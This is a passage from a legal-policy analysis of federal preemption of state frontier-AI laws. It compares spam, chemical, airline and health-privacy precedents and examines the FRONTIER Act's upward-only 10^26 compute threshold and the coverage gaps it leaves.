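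California's law would probably also have failed against spammers who hid their identities, since a sender who forges a return address is unlikely to ask for consent. It would more plausibly have protected Californians from legitimate marketers, who would have needed permission before emailing them. Californians lost that protection, and it is unknown how much the threat of private suits would have added.

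Frontier AI developers are much more like the retailers than the spammers, since they are few, large and easy to find. Most of them would probably comply with a federal act, so the content of its rules would matter a great deal. The spam case also shows how long a weak federal rule can last. The spam act's opt-out rule has been in place for more than two decades. The FTC reviewed its spam regulations in 2019 and left them unchanged, but only Congress could have replaced the opt-out rule with a consent rule.

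### Chemicals and a pause with a deadline

The 2016 reform of the Toxic Substances Control Act combines preemption with a safeguard against federal delay. The EPA selects high-priority chemicals and evaluates their risks. Under a rule known as pause preemption, states may not adopt new restrictions on a chemical once the EPA publishes the scope of its evaluation, though they can keep enforcing existing ones.

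The pause ends when the EPA publishes its evaluation or misses its deadline, which is three years after the evaluation starts, or three and a half with an extension. If the EPA finds no unreasonable risk, states lose the power to restrict the uses it examined. If it finds an unreasonable risk, states can act until a federal rule takes effect. States can also apply for waivers.

The deadline has mattered because the EPA has been slow. In December 2019, it designated twenty chemicals as high priority, and it published the scopes of their evaluations about nine months later. Even with extensions, the deadlines had all passed by the end of June 2023. The agency finished the first of these evaluations, for the flame retardant TCEP, in September 2024, and finished the one for formaldehyde in January 2025.

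The pause on new state rules for these chemicals therefore lasted less than three years. If it had lasted until the EPA finished each evaluation, states would have waited four years to act on TCEP, and in January 2025 they would still have been unable to act on eighteen of the twenty.

Even a finished evaluation does not restrict a chemical by itself. In December 2016, the EPA began evaluating its first ten chemicals under the reform, which were exempt from the pause. Its first final rule based on one of these evaluations, a ban on chrysotile asbestos, came more than seven years later, in March 2024. The EPA took that long despite having decades of experience and a statutory timetable. Delay is therefore likely under the FRONTIER Act, which would give a new office in the Commerce Department 180 days to write its main rules.

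Congress could copy the chemicals model by blocking new state duties on frontier AI only until the deadline for federal rules. If the agency missed the deadline, states could act again without another vote in Congress. Companies would still get a period with no new state rules, and they would have a reason to help the agency finish on time.

### Airline deregulation as the case for preemption

Before 1978, the federal Civil Aeronautics Board controlled interstate fares and decided which airlines could fly which routes. It had no power over flights within one state. Airlines that flew only within California or Texas charged far less than federally regulated airlines for similar distances, and supporters of deregulation used this comparison to persuade Congress.

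The Airline Deregulation Act phased out the Civil Aeronautics Board's controls. It also barred states from regulating fares, routes and services, so that they could not replace the federal controls with their own.

Passengers gained substantially from lower fares. The Government Accountability Office found in 2006 that the median fare had fallen by almost 40 percent since 1980, after inflation. That figure overstates the effect of deregulation, because fares had already been falling as aircraft improved. Steven Morrison and Clifford Winston's *The Evolution of the Airline Industry* (1995) estimates that fares in 1993 were 22 percent lower than they would have been under continued regulation. Preemption explains only part of that difference, because federal controls had been the main thing keeping fares high.

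Supporters of an AI moratorium can reasonably cite airline deregulation as proof that removing rules at both levels of government can help the public. But Congress had forty years of experience with the rules it was removing, and had direct evidence from unregulated routes of what would happen without them. There is no such evidence about frontier AI. The act deregulated prices and routes but kept federal safety regulation of aircraft.

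The 1978 preemption of state aviation laws was also narrow. Bullock points out that most of these laws survived, including those on airport zoning and liability for damaged luggage. He contrasts this with the 2025 moratorium on state AI laws, which would have been like preempting every state law on airplanes in 1978.

The Supreme Court read even this seemingly narrow clause broadly. In *Morales v. Trans World Airlines* (1992), it held that the clause barred state attorneys general from using their consumer protection laws against misleading fare advertisements, because such enforcement related to rates. Passengers now depend mainly on the federal Transportation Department for protection against unfair practices. Courts could read an AI act that displaced state laws "relating to" model development just as broadly.

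### How health privacy's floor works

Health privacy is the best-known example of floor preemption. Federal regulations under the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act of 1996 (HIPAA) set minimum privacy rules for health care providers and insurers, most of which had to comply by April 2003.

A state provision gives way only if it fails two tests. It must be "contrary" to the federal rule, meaning that a provider can't obey both or that the state provision obstructs the federal law's purposes. It must also not be "more stringent". The regulations define a more stringent provision as one that does at least one of the following:

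- restricts a use or disclosure of health information that the federal rule allows
- gives patients greater rights to see or correct their records
- gives patients more information about how others use their records, or about their rights
- makes consent harder to obtain too broadly or under pressure
- requires longer or more detailed record-keeping about disclosures
- otherwise protects the patient's privacy more

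For example, the federal rule generally gives a provider 30 days to supply records that a patient requests, while California requires copies within 15 days. A provider can obey both by meeting the shorter deadline, so California's rule is not preempted. A state provision that barred patients from seeing records the federal rule entitles them to see would be preempted, because it would be both contrary to the federal rule and less protective.

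The hospital or insurer makes the first decision, usually on a lawyer's advice. If somebody sues, a court decides. The Department of Health and Human Services considered issuing advisory opinions on whether particular state laws were more stringent but dropped the idea in the final regulations. It has a separate process for granting exceptions for certain state laws, such as those needed to prevent fraud.

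Because the federal law is only a floor, providers that work in several states have to compare those states' laws provision by provision. Amalia Miller and Catherine Tucker found in *Privacy Protection and Technology Diffusion* (2009) that state laws restricting hospitals' disclosure of health information reduced adoption of electronic medical records by more than 24 percent. Their estimate mostly reflects the strictness of the laws, not differences between them, so a single strict federal rule might have had a similar effect. But Congress could use a ceiling to stop states from passing such strict laws, which a floor allows.

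HIPAA's approach would suit Representative Trahan's proposed floor for AI better than a test that compares whole laws. A court could keep Illinois's audit duty and apply whichever incident deadline is shorter, without having to decide whether Illinois's act is stricter overall than the federal one.

Comparing state and federal rules by stringency works well for health records because each provision can be judged by one standard, the patient's privacy. AI safety duties sometimes conflict with each other. For example, a state might require developers to publish detailed results from tests of their models' knowledge of biological weapons, while a federal rule keeps those results secret so that terrorists can't use them. Neither rule is obviously more stringent. Congress could let an agency resolve such disputes, as it did for real estate settlements, but the agency could also use that power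 to weaken state laws.

### A threshold that only goes up

Federal spam law shows what can happen when Congress writes a rule into statute and gives no agency the power to strengthen it. The FRONTIER Act's definition of a frontier model has a similar problem. It uses the same threshold of 10^26 operations as the laws of California, New York and Illinois.

Many leading models already fall below the threshold. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, discloses in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026 used less than the threshold amount, including some that advanced the frontier. According to a post quoted in *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), the figure includes the reinforcement learning done after initial training. One commenter there thinks Anthropic's largest models may still exceed the threshold.

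The bill also counts this later training. A model trained with 8 × 10^25 operations initially and 3 × 10^25 in reinforcement learning reaches a total of 1.1 × 10^26, so it qualifies. The Claude models that were below the threshold remain below it, because Anthropic's figures already include both stages.

Suppose a company trains a model called Large with 2 × 10^26 operations. A year later it finds better methods and trains a more capable model, Small, with 6 × 10^25. Training Large makes the company a frontier developer, and its revenue and spending put it in the bill's top group. But most duties apply to particular models, as the text from the U.S. House of Representatives shows:

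| Duty or power | Large | Small |
|---|---|---|
| Published safety framework | Must cover it | May leave it out |
| Transparency report at release | Required | Not required |
| Yearly audit | Checks compliance with the framework | Checks it only if the framework covers it |
| Incident report within 72 hours | Required | Not required, even if thieves copy the model |
| Regular reports on risks from internal use | Required | Not required |
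| Review by a licensed outside assessor | Covers its catastrophic risks | Need not cover its risks |
| Emergency suspension | Possible | Not possible, unless an order against Large extends to it |

The last exception is fairly narrow. An order against Large would also cover models made by modifying it, and models developed after the order that rely substantially on its outputs. If the company trained Small independently, or before the order, the Secretary of Commerce could not suspend Small under the act. A competitor that never trained a model above the line would have no duties, however capable its models were.

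The gap also has a drawback for the company. The act's procedural protections cover only frontier models, so officials could still try to use export controls against Small, as they did against Fable 5.

### Why the regulator could not fix it

The Under Secretary of Commerce would have to review the threshold at least every two years but could only raise it, as the summary from Rep. Lori Trahan's office confirms. The bill nevertheless directs the Under Secretary to aim for a level that captures the models that present catastrophic risk, and to take account of more efficient training methods. Such methods let developers build a dangerous model with less computing, which is a reason to lower the threshold, but the Under Secretary could not do so.

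If training became three times as efficient each year, a model that needs 2 × 10^26 operations to train today would need about 6.7 × 10^25 next year and 2.2 × 10^25 the year after. By the first required review, a developer could reproduce Large with about a fifth of the computing that triggers the act.

A sensible reason to allow increases is that developers train more large models each year, and some of those will be ordinary by the standards of the time. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast that between 45 and 148 models will exceed 10^26 operations by the end of 2028, and between 103 and 306 will exceed 10^25. Such forecasts depend on estimates of how much computing developers use. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish says outsiders have generally overestimated this for Claude, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026).

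McCandlish also says that relying on the 10^26 threshold left an incident involving Hugging Face outside the rules. Since June 2026, Anthropic has proposed a threshold of 10^25 for large developers. Anthropic expects the lower threshold to affect it more than most competitors because it thinks its training is more efficient. That makes the proposal harder to dismiss as an attempt to burden rivals, although a large company can afford compliance more easily than a small one.

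24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) reports David Sacks's objection that a bill he attributes to Anthropic, with a computing threshold of 10^25, would eventually cover most of Silicon Valley. That concern is reasonable for a rule based on computing alone. But under the FRONTIER Act, a startup that spent less than $1 billion on AI over three years would only have to file transparency and incident reports, even if the threshold were lowered to 10^25. Congress could exempt small companies from those too.

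Other measures also have weaknesses. Kaplan discusses pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text before reinforcement learning. It tracks capability more directly than the amount of computing does, but doesn't reflect what the model learns later. A test of dangerous capabilities would be better in principle, but a developer would have to run it before knowing whether the law applied.

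The bill deals with what its rules require much better than with which models they cover. The Under Secretary would have to review the minimum requirements for safety frameworks every year and could strengthen them, but the stronger requirements would still apply only to models above the threshold.

### What states could do about smaller models

The three state frontier laws would not cover Small either. The state legislatures could now lower the threshold to 10^25 by amendment, but the FRONTIER Act would make the result of such an amendment less certain.

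The bill's limits on state transparency and audit rules refer to frontier models, so California could argue that they don't stop it from requiring a safety framework for Small. The company would reply that the preemption section refers to "an AI model", not a frontier model, and that Congress wanted one national rule on the whole subject. California seems to have the better argument, since courts normally apply a statute's own definitions. If California won, states could regulate smaller models but not larger ones, which is an odd way to divide the work. If the Under Secretary raised the threshold, states could regulate more models.

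Incident reporting is a more serious problem because the bill's wording on it is looser and could cover smaller models. If thieves copied Small, the federal act would not require a report, and a court might hold that no state could require one either.

States would keep some indirect options. They could refuse to buy AI from developers that don't publish safety frameworks for all their advanced models, because the bill leaves state procurement alone. They could also regulate the businesses that use Small, as long as they imposed no duties on its developer. States couldn't rely on either option to learn that someone had stolen the model.

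Congress could fix most of this with two small changes. It could let the Under Secretary lower the threshold as well as raise it, so that federal duties could continue to cover the most dangerous models. It could also limit the ban on state incident reporting to models that the federal act covers, so that states could require reports on the rest.
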